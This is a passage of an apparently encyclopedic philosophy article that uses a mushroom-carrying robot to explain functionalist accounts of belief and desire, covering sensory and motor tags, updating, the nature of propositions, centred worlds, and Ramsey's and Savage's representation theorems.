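Suppose the robot gives the small cube a probability of 0.9 and the large one 0.1, and the signal has a probability of 0.1 given the small cube and 0.3 given the large one. After the signal, the probability of the small cube is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.03) = 0.75. The probability of the large cube has risen from 0.1 to 0.25, but the small cube is still more probable because it started with a much higher probability.

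A fixed sensor model is still too rigid. A bump lit from above can produce the same signal as a hollow lit from below, and a robot that spends a week in a hall with lamps in the floor should learn to interpret such signals differently. So Schwarz merges the sensor model into the robot's main probability function. P now covers signals as well as conditions in the environment, and P_old(S | Eᵢ) takes the place of π(S | Eᵢ). The right-hand side of Bayes' theorem then simplifies to P_old(Eᵢ | S), and for every proposition A we get

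P_new(A) = P_old(A | S)

The robot conditionalises in the classical way after all, on the signal itself. Schwarz's last step is to require only that P contain some element that becomes certain when the signal arrives. This element can be a bare tag such as "A" or "B", so a mushroom finder doesn't need detailed opinions about electrical events in its camera. If an engineer installs photoreceptors with different electrical outputs, she has to change the wiring between signals and tags, but she may be able to leave the database unchanged.

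Let W be the set of worlds and I a set with one tag for each possible signal. The new space of possibilities is the product W × I, which contains every pair ⟨w, i⟩ of a world and a tag. The proposition that the cloth is green becomes the set of pairs whose world has a green cloth. Schwarz calls this a real proposition, by analogy with numbers. A set that restricts only the tag is an imaginary proposition, and any other set with a probability is a complex one.

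In Schwarz's example the robot looks at the tablecloth and starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of red, green and blue. Call the tag for the signal it is about to receive t. Its probability is 1/4 given green and 1/8 given red or blue. Multiplying these by 1/3 gives the probabilities of the pairs:

| | Tag t | Any other tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/24 | 7/24 | 1/3 |
| Green | 2/24 | 6/24 | 1/3 |
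| Blue | 1/24 | 7/24 | 1/3 |
| Total | 4/24 | 20/24 | 1 |

When the signal arrives, t becomes certain and only the first column remains. Dividing its entries by 4/24 gives 1/4 for red, 1/2 for green and 1/4 for blue. If we consider only the colours, the robot has Jeffrey conditionalised with these values as its inputs. The inputs are the old probabilities of the colours conditional on the tag, which answers Carnap's question about them.

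To deal with a second look, the robot must distinguish receiving t now from receiving it a moment ago. It needs this distinction anyway, because a robot approaching a wall may get a signal that indicates a distance of 5 metres and then one that indicates 4, and it shouldn't conclude that one of them was faulty. Schwarz therefore adds a time coordinate to the pairs.

Suppose the robot hasn't moved and the light hasn't changed. Having received t, it expects t again, with probability 0.96 if the cloth is green and 0.94 if it is red or blue. When t arrives again, the probability of green rises from 0.5 to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.47), or about 0.505. Suppose instead that the robot looks from the other side of the table and receives a different signal, whose tag has probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue, regardless of the earlier signal. The probability of green then rises from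 0.5 to 2/3. The robot can respond differently in the two cases because its probabilities for future tags depend on the tags it has already received. It will respond sensibly only if its initial probabilities were sensible, which the construction does not guarantee.

### Are the probabilities of tags beliefs?

Before the robot looks, its probability for t is 4/24, or 1/6. Schwarz prefers not to call this a belief, because he reserves that word for attitudes to ways the world might be. On his view the probabilities of tags largely encode dispositions to change one's beliefs. In the table, "green and t" has twice the probability of "red and t", so the signal would make the robot twice as confident of green as of red. We could instead say that t is true if and only if the corresponding signal arrives, and that the robot believes to degree 1/6 that it will, but this would credit the robot with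 beliefs about electrochemistry that it couldn't recognise as such.

This explanation works well for comparisons within a column but less well for the 1/6 itself. If we doubled every number in the column for t and reduced the other column to match, the robot would respond to the signal as before. But the value of looking would change, because whether the robot should pay for a look at the cloth before betting on the colour depends on how likely it is to get a signal that would change its bet. So the probability of a tag helps to guide choice, much as a belief does. Schwarz can accept this and still deny that the probability is a belief, on the ground that beliefs represent the world and tags don't.

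A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that we need no special propositions because experience itself is certain. A demon might deceive you about whether a litmus strip is red, but not about your experience of a red strip. Schwarz answered that we still have to explain what this experience is. It is plausibly a neurochemical event, and we don't become certain of detailed neurochemical facts whenever we open our eyes. He added that we can treat imaginary propositions as primitive "modes of presentation" under which we are certain of our experiences. This fits poorly with the paper, which tries to avoid modes of presentation. If a tag presents an experience, it can be right or wrong about that experience.

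The mechanism might also be unreliable. Schwarz's *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence* explains that the standard picture assumes an agent is certain to update on E if E is true and certain not to if E is false. Real agents are not so sensitive, and Isaacs and Russell (2023) look for an account of updating that drops the assumption. Tags help a little, because becoming certain of t doesn't commit the robot to any claim about the world that could be false. A loose wire might still make the wrong tag certain. We could then count whatever arrives beyond the loose wire as the signal, and treat the fault as one more reason why a given tag is imperfect evidence about the cloth.

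Schwarz speculates that in people the relevant signal may come from well inside the nervous system. Exact conditionalisation on a large probability function is often computationally intractable, so sensory modules might first produce a single guess about the surroundings and pass it to the main probability function as input. This could explain why one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer to someone who knows that the two are equal. The module doesn't have access to her knowledge. She conditionalises on the tag that goes with the guess rather than on the proposition that one line is longer, since she never becomes certain of that proposition.

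Schwarz also suggests that an agent with such an extra dimension in its probability space would be tempted to believe in non-physical facts that only experience can reveal. Haze (2023), in *Modal Inertness and the Zombie Argument*, extends this idea to the zombie argument. According to that argument, we can conceive of a world physically just like ours in which nobody is conscious, so such a world is possible, and therefore materialism is false. Haze accepts the possibility but rejects the last step. If "I am seeing this" expresses an imaginary proposition, it doesn't describe the world, so adding it or its negation to a description of a possible world doesn't change which world we have described. Haze adds that even if consciousness is a genuine property that the sentence ascribes, our feeling of certainty gives us no reason to think that anyone has it, because the feeling belongs to the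 imaginary proposition.

Haze admits in a footnote that it is unclear what to say about sentences that combine the two kinds of proposition, such as "the cloth is green or I am seeing this". The robot's P assigns them probabilities, but they don't simply describe a way for the world to be. Schwarz suggested to Haze counting a sentence as true at a world if it is true at some pair containing that world. Since the product space pairs every world with every tag, "t" and "not t" would then both be true at every world, although "t and not t" would be true at none. This definition is consistent, but it isn't what we ordinarily mean by truth, which supports Schwarz's reluctance to speak of belief here.

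### What the robot chooses between

To compare expected utilities, the robot also needs a list of options, and an act it can perform may not be one of them. In *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz describes Bob, who correctly suspects that the button in front of him is a light switch. Bob can turn on the light by pressing the button. But he isn't certain what the button does, so he should consider what else might happen when he presses it. "Turn on the light by pressing the button" is therefore not one of his options.

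The hatch raises the same problem. Suppose the floor in front of it is wet. If the robot sends its usual current to the wheels, it has a 0.5 chance of getting through, with utility 6, and a 0.5 chance of sliding into a pit, with utility −10. Sending the current is worth 0.5 · 6 + 0.5 · (−10) = −2, so the robot should stay put, which is worth 2. But L, the proposition that it carries the mushrooms through, still has a value of 6, because the robot doesn't slide into the pit at any world where L is true. If we treat L as an option, we wrongly rank it above staying put.

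In 1981 Lewis identified an agent's options with the most specific propositions that the agent can make true at will. Schwarz objects in *What are our options?* that by raising his hand he also makes it true that he raises his hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This is more specific than the proposition that he raises his hand, but it includes a fact he cannot control.

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) explains that the options have to meet two demands that are hard to satisfy together. An option must not settle anything the agent is unsure about, yet it must be specific enough to distinguish the act from every other act the agent could choose. Bodily movements fail the first demand. Raising your arms entails that you are not paralysed, so if it were an option, your wish not to be paralysed would give you a reason to raise them.

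Perhaps the options are intentions or decisions to act. This has some appeal, since deciding now what to cook tonight produces only an intention, and an anxious person may make a decision just to stop worrying. In a doctoral thesis, Mullen (2018) argues that your options are typically decisions you are certain you can make. Schwarz tests the idea on Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and so in effect chooses among thousands of settings of his joints. An intention to hit the target doesn't distinguish these settings. A decision to put his joints in exactly one of them would, but he doesn't know which decision that is. If we offered him a prize for making it, he could fail to win without being irrational. Even with just two options, left and right, an agent might be unsure what she has decided, or whether she has the willpower to decide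 it.

Jeffrey also made a proposal about action, which philosophers have largely forgotten. He suggested that to choose is to adopt a set of probabilities, such as 0.8 for moving left and 0.2 for staying in place. But if the robot learns that the floor is slippery, these may have to change to 0.5 and 0.5. Jeffrey doesn't explain how the robot's beliefs and the act together determine the new probabilities, so the input problem arises for action too.

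Schwarz solves this the same way as before. For each motor command X, the robot's probability space contains a tag X*, which doesn't describe the command or its effects. The robot compares the expected utilities of the tags. When it selects X*, it becomes certain of X* and its machinery issues X. Let G* be the tag for the usual current to the wheels. On the wet floor, the robot's probability for getting through the hatch given G* is 0.5, so G* has an expected utility of −2. On a dry floor the probability might be 0.95, which would give G* an expected utility of 0.95 · 6 + 0.05 · (−10) = 5.2. The robot learns these probabilities by selecting G* and observing what happens. People can also decide to picture a scene or to travel to Paris in the summer, so for them Schwarz replaces motor commands with "control states", a broader class of internal states that direct behaviour in line with beliefs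 and desires.

We can now specify the role's inputs and outputs without first knowing what the robot believes. A sensory tag belongs to whichever signal makes the robot certain of it, and a motor tag belongs to whichever command the robot triggers by selecting it. But what the tags indicate about cloths or hatches depends on P, not on the wiring.

One difficult case is a demon that monitors your brain and will strike you down as soon as you are about to decide to turn left. Your probability space still has a tag for turning left, although you can't bring about the corresponding control state. Schwarz excludes this case by stipulation, because he restricts decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. In a footnote he describes a worse case, in which you merely suspect that there is such a demon. Your suspicion seems to be a reason not to decide to turn left. But if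 you do decide to turn left, there was no demon to stop you, so your probability of being struck down given that decision is 0, and the threat doesn't count against the decision. A functionalist could reply that the role only has to hold approximately and that such demons are rare.

In *Newly published*, Schwarz also wondered why perception seems to have a non-physical character while choice raises no equally striking puzzle. A reader suggested that the traditional problem of free will is such a puzzle. Schwarz found the suggestion intriguing but wasn't sure.

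Tags also make it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. Someone may select the tag for saying "yes" when offered cake and the tag for saying "no" when offered a saucer of mud, so she has no stable preference between the tags even though her desires haven't changed. Economists therefore define preferences over functions that assign an outcome to each state of the world. To work out which function she chose when she said "yes", we need to know what she thought would happen in each state if she said it. The record of her movements doesn't include these beliefs, which are part of what an interpreter is trying to find out.

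## Which features of the set of possibilities are arbitrary

Any objects can serve as tags for signals and commands, as long as we link each tag to the right one. The same may be true of the worlds, although some features of the set W of worlds affect what we claim about the robot.

### What propositions have to do

In *Functionalism and the nature of propositions*, Schwarz concludes that the objects of P and V in a functionalist account must have Boolean structure, that there must be enough propositions of the right variety, and that a rule must connect propositions to choices.

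Boolean structure lets us combine propositions with *and*, *or* and *not* according to the usual laws. For example, "A and (B or C)" must be the same proposition as "(A and B) or (A and C)". Schwarz would accept a slightly weaker structure, which he calls pre-Boolean, where these can be two propositions as long as they always have the same probability. Bricker (1983) starts from a Boolean algebra of propositions and then represents it by sets of worlds. Schwarz (2018), in *Semantic possibility*, objects to this order of construction because we don't have a well-defined stock of propositions to begin with.

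Even an infinite set of propositions may lack the variety we need. If every proposition in it entailed that it is raining, we couldn't use the set to describe an agent who is unsure whether it is raining.

The last demand is for a choice rule, which specifies, for each choice the agent could make, which propositions would be true if the agent made it. A choice here is a physical event, such as a current reaching the wheels. Without this rule, P and V would yield no predictions, because a high V for a proposition wouldn't favour one movement over another. The signal rule plays the same role for inputs, linking camera signals to what the robot becomes certain of. In *Semantic possibility*, Schwarz states the demand more generally. When we choose, we bring about a concrete and fully specific situation, so we need a "selection" relation that pairs every such situation with the object that represents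 it.

### Four candidates

Lewis believed that other possible worlds are concrete universes, as real as ours. If propositions are sets of these worlds, they automatically have Boolean structure, because *and*, *or* and *not* become the intersection, union and complement of sets. When an agent turns left, it makes true the set of worlds in which a counterpart of the agent turns left. A counterpart is, roughly, someone in another world who resembles the agent closely enough. But there may not be enough of these worlds. Lewis counts things as parts of one world only if they are connected in space and time, so none of his worlds consists of two unconnected universes. Yet someone might wonder whether reality consists of two such universes, and P should be able to represent her uncertainty.

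English sentences don't form a Boolean algebra. "It is wet and cold" and "it is cold and wet" are different sentences, but the Boolean laws would make them one proposition. English sentences might form a pre-Boolean algebra, though Schwarz thinks that ambiguity and vagueness arguably rule out even that. Sentences are fairly varied, and they allow a simple choice rule, on which an agent who turns left makes true "I turn left" and everything it entails. Schwarz denies that using sentences is circular, even though they get their meanings from the beliefs of English speakers, which are what we want to explain. The account doesn't use those meanings, Schwarz argues, because P is a function from strings of words to numbers, and an agent has this P if its choices match. This reply works only if we can write the choice rule without relying on what the strings mean, for example as a list of the strings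 that go with each movement.

Treating sentences as the objects of knowledge and probability also causes logical problems. Schwarz (2013), in *Variations on a montagovian theme*, surveys results that severely limit such notions, and argues that we can avoid these limits by using sets of worlds instead. Richard Montague proved one such result in 1963. With some arithmetic, we can construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "G does not follow from what the agent knows". If G did follow from what she knows, it would be true, since only truths follow from knowledge, and so it would not follow. Hence G does not follow from what she knows, and since this is equivalent to G, we have proved G. But if the agent knows the principles we just used, she can prove G too, so G does follow from what she knows, which is a contradiction. The construction depends on how G is spelled, so it doesn't carry over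 to sets of worlds, which have no spelling.

A structured proposition is a list of individuals, relations and logical operators. When a robot N turns left, it makes the list ⟨N, turning left⟩ true, along with all the lists that this one entails. Schwarz doubts that such lists can provide both the right variety and a good choice rule, though he doesn't say why. One difficulty may be that the list contains N itself, but a robot that has forgotten which robot it is can still decide to turn left.

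Other philosophers hold that propositions are primitive, not sets, sentences, lists or anything else we already recognise. We can postulate as many as we like and give them Boolean structure, but it is mysterious why a robot that turns left should make true just these featureless objects and not others. Fitts develops this complaint in *The Propositional Benacerraf Problem* by adapting an argument of Lewis's. Suppose that some relation connects the actual world with the proposition that snow is white, but not with the proposition that snow is green. If this relation depends on what each proposition is like in itself, the two must differ in themselves. But the only difference we can cite is that one of them goes with worlds where snow is white, which is what we wanted to explain. If the relation doesn't depend on what the propositions are like, it is an unexplained necessary connection between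 abstract objects and the concrete world. Fitts doesn't regard the argument as decisive, and mentions Peter van Inwagen's reply that it would also threaten set membership.

### Renaming the worlds at the hatch

Schwarz prefers to build worlds from features. We list the relevant features of a concrete situation and obtain the other worlds by varying the entries, so that a proposition is a region in the space of all combinations. In the version of the hatch example where the robot can see rust, there are three features with two values each, and therefore eight worlds. Suppose that before it looks or decides, the robot gives each act a probability of 0.5, whatever the hatch is like. We can call the worlds 1 to 8:

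| World | Description | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean hatch, keeps mushrooms, robot carries them through | 0.275 | 10 |
| 2 | clean hatch, destroys mushrooms, robot carries them through | 0.025 | 0 |
| 3 | rusty hatch, keeps mushrooms, robot carries them through | 0.025 | 10 |
| 4 | rusty hatch, destroys mushrooms, robot carries them through | 0.175 | 0 |
| 5 | clean hatch, keeps mushrooms, robot stays put | 0.275 | 2 |
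| 6 | clean hatch, destroys mushrooms, robot stays put | 0.025 | 2 |
| 7 | rusty hatch, keeps mushrooms, robot stays put | 0.025 | 2 |
| 8 | rusty hatch, destroys mushrooms, robot stays put | 0.175 | 2 |

The choice rule links sending the usual current to the wheels with {1, 2, 3, 4}, and sending no current with {5, 6, 7, 8}. To keep the table short, let the camera signal from a rusty hatch make the robot certain of {3, 4, 7, 8}, without a separate tag. We can now predict what the robot does without using the descriptions. After the signal for rust, for example, sending the current has an expected utility of (0.025 · 10 + 0.175 · 0)/0.2 = 1.25, and sending no current has an expected utility of 2, so the robot stays put, just as it did before we replaced the worlds with numbers.

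The same holds for any renaming. Let f be a one-to-one mapping from W onto another set W′. If A is a subset of W, let f(A) be the set of the new names of its members. We carry the two functions along as follows:

P′(f(A)) = P(A) and V′(f(w)) = V(w)

We also carry the linking rules along. If a command or signal went with A, it now goes with f(A). Because f is one-to-one, the new name of "A and E" is "f(A) and f(E)", and similarly for *or* and *not*, so P′ obeys the laws of probability. For any evidence E with a probability above 0,

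P′(f(A) | f(E)) = P′(f(A and E)) / P′(f(E)) = P(A and E) / P(E) = P(A | E)

After any signal, then, the robot's new P′ is still the renamed version of its new P. The values of propositions stay the same too:

V′(f(A)) = the sum, over all w in A, of P′(f(w) | f(A)) · V′(f(w)) = the sum, over all w in A, of P(w | A) · V(w) = V(A)

So every command has the same expected utility under both descriptions, whatever signals have arrived, and we predict the same behaviour. If we use causal expected utility, we must also rename the states, and then each term P(s) · V(a and s) keeps its value.

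This result also clarifies the problem with primitive propositions. We can't learn anything about hatches from numbers either, but numbers work well as worlds because we have specified which movements and signals go with which numbers. We could use primitive objects as labels in the same way. They are mysterious only if we expect them to match the right movements without a rule from us.

### Sets, functions and thermometers

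In *Propositional unity*, King (2012) treats this freedom as a defect. We could identify the proposition that the hatch keeps mushrooms with the set {1, 3, 5, 7}, or with the characteristic function of that set, which maps these four worlds to T and the other four to F. King asks "which is it?", since the set and the function are different things.

His objection goes back to Paul Benacerraf's 1965 discussion of numbers. In Benacerraf's story, which Fitts retells, two children learn arithmetic as set theory. For Ernie, each number is the set of all smaller numbers. For Johnny, each number after 0 is the set whose only member is the number just before it. Both systems work equally well as arithmetic, but Ernie insists that 3 is a member of 17, and Johnny denies it. No possible reason could favour either side, and Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets.

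King also asks what T and F are. Stalnaker had answered that any two objects will do. King tries Los Angeles and New York, and asks whether a proposition is true or false at a world that the function maps to Los Angeles. Only a stipulation could settle this. We would also need a stipulation if propositions were sets of worlds, since we could count a set as false at its members instead of true. King concludes that treating propositions as functions or as sets can't explain why they have truth conditions.

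Schwarz accepts that functionalism doesn't single out the set or the function, and he doesn't see how a more complicated account of the role would help. The proof above supports him, because we can rewrite any further clause about worlds in terms of their new names. But he denies that this is a problem. We can represent an object's temperature by 12 on the Celsius scale, by about 54 on the Fahrenheit scale, or by the set that John von Neumann used for the number 12. It would be confused to ask which of these really is the temperature. We use propositions in the same way, to describe a physical state.

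Schwarz can answer the question about Los Angeles in the same way. We stipulate which city marks the worlds where the proposition is true, just as we stipulate where zero is on a thermometer. The robot's belief is about the hatch because of the belief's role, and the function only helps us describe that role.

King considers a similar view in a footnote, on which propositions are a device for describing an agent's attitudes. He replies that on this view there are no propositions in his sense, because "Propositions aren't a theorist's invention". For him, the same things are believed and asserted, are true or false, and are named by that-clauses. An example from Schwarz shows the appeal of this idea. When Bob tells Alice that the coffee shop is closed, there seems to be one thing that Bob believes and asserts, that Alice comes to believe, and that entails that there is a coffee shop. A single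 kind of entity would explain all this neatly, as a reader of Schwarz's blog pointed out in defence of King. Lewis was less hopeful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* quotes his remark that our conception of propositions may be "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata".

Schwarz argues that that-clauses don't behave like names of such entities. Suppose Carol believes that Bob is overseas, while Bob is in fact hiding in the closet. In one sense, Carol believes that the man in the closet is overseas, but she presumably doesn't believe the obviously false proposition expressed by "the man in the closet is overseas". In some areas of logic it matters whether one has proved "p and q" or "q and p", but seeing that a ball is red and round is the same as seeing that it is round and red. So "that" seems to introduce a more finely structured object after "prove" than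 after "see". Schwarz doesn't claim that these problems refute the view. But even if King is right about English, it is hard to see how he could object to our description of the mushroom robot, which uses no that-clauses. No fact about the robot's circuits could be a reason to prefer the set to the function.

King's own propositions may also face the objection. He identifies the proposition that Michael swims with the fact that Michael and the property of swimming stand in a certain relation derived from the syntax of sentences. Caplan and Tillman (2013) argue in *Benacerraf's revenge* that this view does no better than its set-theoretic rivals. Fitts explains that one could instead choose a larger fact, which includes how speakers interpret the relation. King later settled on the smaller fact because it is more economical.

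### Choices that matter

The grain of W matters because a coarser set of worlds can leave out real differences, as a thermometer that can only read "hot" or "cold" does, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit is harmless. If we merged worlds 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, we could still predict what the robot does at this hatch by giving the merged worlds suitable average utilities. But we couldn't give K a probability of 0.6 or explain why the robot prefers this hatch to the linked one with the opposite setting.

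Someone might want to distinguish propositions that are true at exactly the same possible worlds, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and a difficult theorem. Jago argues in *Hyperintensional Propositions* that a satisfactory way of adding such distinctions to possible worlds relies on objects very much like structured propositions, and that the two approaches then become interchangeable. If so, the choice between fine-grained worlds and structured propositions is arbitrary, but how finely they distinguish propositions is not.

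We could also add distinctions that don't correspond to any facts. Suppose there are no facts about right and wrong, but we add a moral dimension to W to represent people's moral opinions. Each actual situation then corresponds to many worlds that differ only in morality. Schwarz is open to this, but he warns that we would also have to explain how probabilities over the moral dimension affect choices and respond to sensory input.

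The points of W also need to include the agent's own place and time. Suppose there are exactly two robots of our design. X stands in front of a hatch that keeps mushrooms, and Y stands in front of a hatch that destroys them. Our robot knows all this, and every other fact about the universe except what it will do next, but it can't tell whether it is X or Y. If W contained only whole worlds, it could not represent this uncertainty. We therefore need centred worlds, which are pairs ⟨w, c⟩ of a world w and a centre c that picks out an individual and a time in w. If the robot gives probability 0.6 to being X and 0.4 to being Y, carrying the mushrooms through has an expected utility of 6. If it learns that it is Y, this drops to 0 and the robot stays put, although it has learnt nothing new about the universe as a whole.

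The choice rule has to refer to the centre as well. In a world where X goes forward and Y stays put, both acts take place, so the world alone doesn't determine which one our robot has chosen. The rule must match the current to the wheels with the centred worlds whose central individual goes forward at the central time. Schwarz thinks centred worlds are the most straightforward way to capture such cases, but not the only way.

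It is more controversial whether W should distinguish worlds that differ only in which individual is which. One such world is just like ours except that Alice and Bob have swapped all their qualities and relations. In *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, Schwarz supposes that none of the agent's acts involves the identity of either person, so greeting Alice, for example, is not among them. We can then move probability and utility between the two worlds without affecting the fit with behaviour. Schwarz uses this to fill in Stalnaker's argument that behaviour doesn't settle which individuals our attitudes are about. But he thinks there is a useful notion of belief on which our attitudes ignore such differences, and he would leave them out of W. If we include them, he adds, the resulting indeterminacy is expected and harmless.

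Centred worlds can represent our concern for particular individuals through their relations to us. A father wants his own daughter to be safe and wouldn't accept a perfect duplicate in exchange, but he can distinguish the two because he has raised only one of them. If the daughter and the duplicate had traded places from birth, everything he saw and did would have been the same. Leaving out differences that consist only in such a swap does complicate the account of names. We can't fully explain what "Alice" contributes to a sentence by pointing at Alice, because we still have to settle who counts as Alice at other worlds.

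### Renaming and redistribution

Suppose we swap the names 1 and 2 in the table, and also 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. World 2 is now the one in which the robot carries the mushrooms through a clean hatch that keeps them. It has a probability of 0.275 and a utility of 10. The robot still gives K a probability of 0.6 and still wants the mushrooms safe.

If we instead keep the names and descriptions and swap only the probabilities within each pair, World 1 still has a clean hatch that keeps the mushrooms, but its probability is now 0.025. The total for K falls to 0.4, so we have ascribed a different belief to the robot. We also predict different behaviour, because carrying the mushrooms through now scores about 0.8 at a clean hatch and 8.75 at a rusty one. The robot would stay put at a clean hatch and go through a rusty one.

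If we exchange the utilities as well, our original predictions return. The choice rule and the signal rule need no adjustment, because the two worlds in each pair involve the same act and the same camera signal. The columns for P and V look the same as they do after the renaming, but the descriptions have stayed where they were, so we are now claiming that the robot gives D a probability of 0.6 and wants the mushrooms destroyed. Similarly, if we change a temperature from 12 to 54, we describe roughly the same temperature only if we also switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit; otherwise we are claiming that the object is much hotter. Schwarz makes the same point about emeralds. An agent who gives a high probability to worlds where unobserved emeralds are green has a genuinely different attitude from one who gives a high probability to worlds where they are blue.

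At this hatch, however, a robot that wants the mushrooms destroyed would move exactly like one that wants them safe. The linked hatch and the coin hatch don't distinguish the two robots either, because both robots would score the original hatch at 6, the linked hatch at 4 and the coin hatch at 5.

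## What an agent's preferences can reveal

One more choice would distinguish these two robots. Suppose each can put its mushrooms in a jar that keeps them safe or a furnace that burns them, whatever the setting of the hatch. The robot that wants its mushrooms safe will use the jar, and the one that wants them destroyed will use the furnace. So perhaps the earlier choices were just too few to determine P and V, and a rich enough pattern of choices would fit only one pair.

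Representation theorems seem to support this hope. Each starts from axioms about preference, such as transitivity, which requires an agent who prefers a to b and b to c to prefer a to c. It then shows that any preferences satisfying the axioms are those of someone who maximises expected utility with some P and V. The best-known theorems also establish how far P and V are unique. A 1981 survey by Peter Fishburn already covered 28 of these theorems (cited in Elliott 2021, *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*).

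### Ramsey's method

The robot's choice at the hatch gave us information only about the product of a probability and a utility. Frank Ramsey showed how to separate the two in an essay published in 1931, after his death. He identified one probability without knowing any utilities, then used it to measure the utilities and the other probabilities.

His method uses preferences among prospects such as "the mushrooms are safe if the coin lands heads, and they burn if it doesn't". *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* calls these conditional prospects, because we ordinarily express them with conditional sentences. We start by looking for a proposition p whose truth or falsity makes no difference to the robot, such as that a certain coin lands heads. Ramsey calls such a proposition ethically neutral, although this has nothing to do with morality. Let a and b be two outcomes that the robot doesn't value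 equally, and suppose it is indifferent between "a if p, b if not" and "b if p, a if not". Then

P(p) · V(a) + (1 − P(p)) · V(b) = P(p) · V(b) + (1 − P(p)) · V(a)

which simplifies to

(2P(p) − 1) · (V(a) − V(b)) = 0

Since V(a) and V(b) differ, P(p) must be 1/2. To find this out, we only needed to know that the robot cares whether it gets a or b.

Next we use p to measure utilities. Suppose the robot is indifferent between "a if p, d if not" and "b if p, c if not". All four outcomes have the same probability, so we can cancel it, as MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, do. This leaves V(a) + V(d) = V(b) + V(c), or

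V(a) − V(b) = V(c) − V(d)

The robot's indifference thus reveals that two differences in utility are equal. As with temperature, we can set two points on the scale as we like. Let a burnt mushroom harvest be worth 0 and a safe one 10. If the robot is indifferent between saving part of the harvest and a prospect that saves all of it on heads and none on tails, that part is worth 5. An outcome halfway between that part and the whole harvest is worth 7.5, and one halfway between 5 and 7.5 is worth 6.25. If there are enough outcomes, we can get as close as we like to any number on the scale.

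Finally, we can measure the probability of any other proposition q. We look for an outcome c such that the robot is indifferent between getting c for certain and getting a if q is true and b if not. Then V(c) = P(q) · V(a) + (1 − P(q)) · V(b), so

P(q) = (V(c) − V(b)) / (V(a) − V(b))

If the robot is indifferent between a sure outcome worth 6 and a bet whose outcome is worth 10 if q is true and 0 if q is false, it gives q a probability of 0.6. Carrying the mushrooms through the hatch is a bet of this kind on K. If the robot cares about q for its own sake, the values 10 and 0 must already include how much it cares whether q is true or false.

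The method needs at least one neutral proposition, and philosophers have questioned whether there are any. Donald Davidson, who like Lewis wanted to explain how physical facts determine what people believe and mean, rejected the method for another reason. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, he objected that we have to describe the gambles to the agent in words, so we must already understand its language. We could instead show our wordless robot a coin and two chutes, but we could infer its beliefs about the coin from its choices only if it believed that the coin controlled the chutes.

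### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the most famous theorem of this kind. Savage starts with a set of states and a set of outcomes, each of which specifies everything the agent cares about. He treats an act as a function from states to outcomes. At the hatch, the states are K and D, and the outcomes are that the mushrooms are safe, that they are burnt, and that the robot still has them in hand. Carrying the mushrooms through is the function that assigns *safe* to K and *burnt* to D. With two states and three outcomes, there are nine such functions, and Savage assumes that the agent has preferences among all of them.

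Unlike Ramsey, he begins with probabilities. In an example from Schwarz, an agent prefers the outcome Good to the outcome Bad, and we offer her two bets. The first leads to Good if unobserved emeralds are green and to Bad otherwise. The second leads to Good if they are blue and to Bad otherwise. If she prefers the first bet, she must think that green is more probable than blue. We don't need to know how much she prefers Good to Bad.

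Savage's axioms ensure that these comparisons don't depend on which prizes we use. They also ensure that we can divide the states into events as improbable as we like, which lets us turn the comparisons into numbers. Another axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, it doesn't matter for the preference between them what that outcome is. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all his axioms, there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that she weakly prefers an act f to an act g if and only if

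the sum, over all states s, of P(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ the sum, over all states s, of P(s) · u(g(s))

If there are infinitely many states, we have to group together those in which an act has the same outcome. There is exactly one such P. The utility function u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so any alternative has the form αu + β, with α > 0.

The jar and the furnace are what decision theorists call constant acts, because they lead to the same outcome in every state. Savage's theorem requires a constant act for every outcome. These acts can't all be available, because every sensible agent would then choose the one that guarantees the best outcome. But Elliott points out that it is enough for Savage's theorem if the agent has preferences about acts that she could perform in other circumstances.

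But some constant acts seem impossible in any circumstances. Suppose Karla, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's version of Karl, gives some probability to a meteorite strike that kills all of humanity. She would need preferences about an act that has the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. In 2018, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu proved a version of the theorem that requires only two constant acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even one would be too many.

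Elliott is less worried, because the problem depends on how many things the agent cares about. If only two or three differences matter to her, then for each one there may well be an act that guarantees it. A robot that cares only about mushrooms is much closer to this case than Karla is. But even the jar isn't a constant act if the robot gives some probability to a meteorite smashing it.

Outcomes also can't be complete possible worlds, because then, as Schwarz notes, two alternative acts could never have the same outcome. Mushrooms that the robot put in the jar have a different history from mushrooms it carried through the hatch. So outcomes must leave out some of what happens, and we have to assume that the agent doesn't care about the rest.

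Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also object that the modeller constructs Savage's states, outcomes and acts, which may not match how the agent thinks of her situation. A robot that wants its mushrooms destroyed would also use the jar if it mistook the jar for a furnace. So we can use the jar to tell apart the two robots at the end of the last section only if we already know something about their beliefs.

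### Outcomes whose value depends on the state

Savage's u gives each outcome a single number, which is the same in every state. People often don't value outcomes in this way. Having an umbrella is worth more when it rains. Suppose the hatch keeps mushrooms in winter and destroys them in summer, when fresh ones are plentiful. Safe mushrooms may then be worth much more in state K than in state D. The following table shows the original assignment, with a probability of 0.6 for K, and a rival with a probability of 0.2:

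| | Original: K (0.6) | Original: D (0.4) | Rival: K (0.2) | Rival: D (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms safe | 10 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Mushrooms in hand | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Mushrooms burnt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the rival assignment, carrying the mushrooms through the hatch has an expected utility of 0.2 · 30 + 0.8 · 0 = 6, and staying put has 0.2 · 6 + 0.8 · 1 = 2. These are the original numbers. The jar still scores 10, since 0.2 · 30 + 0.8 · 5 = 10, and the linked hatch, which keeps mushrooms only in state D, still scores 4. In fact all nine acts keep their scores. We can see why if we write u(s, o) for the utility of outcome o in state s. The two assignments satisfy

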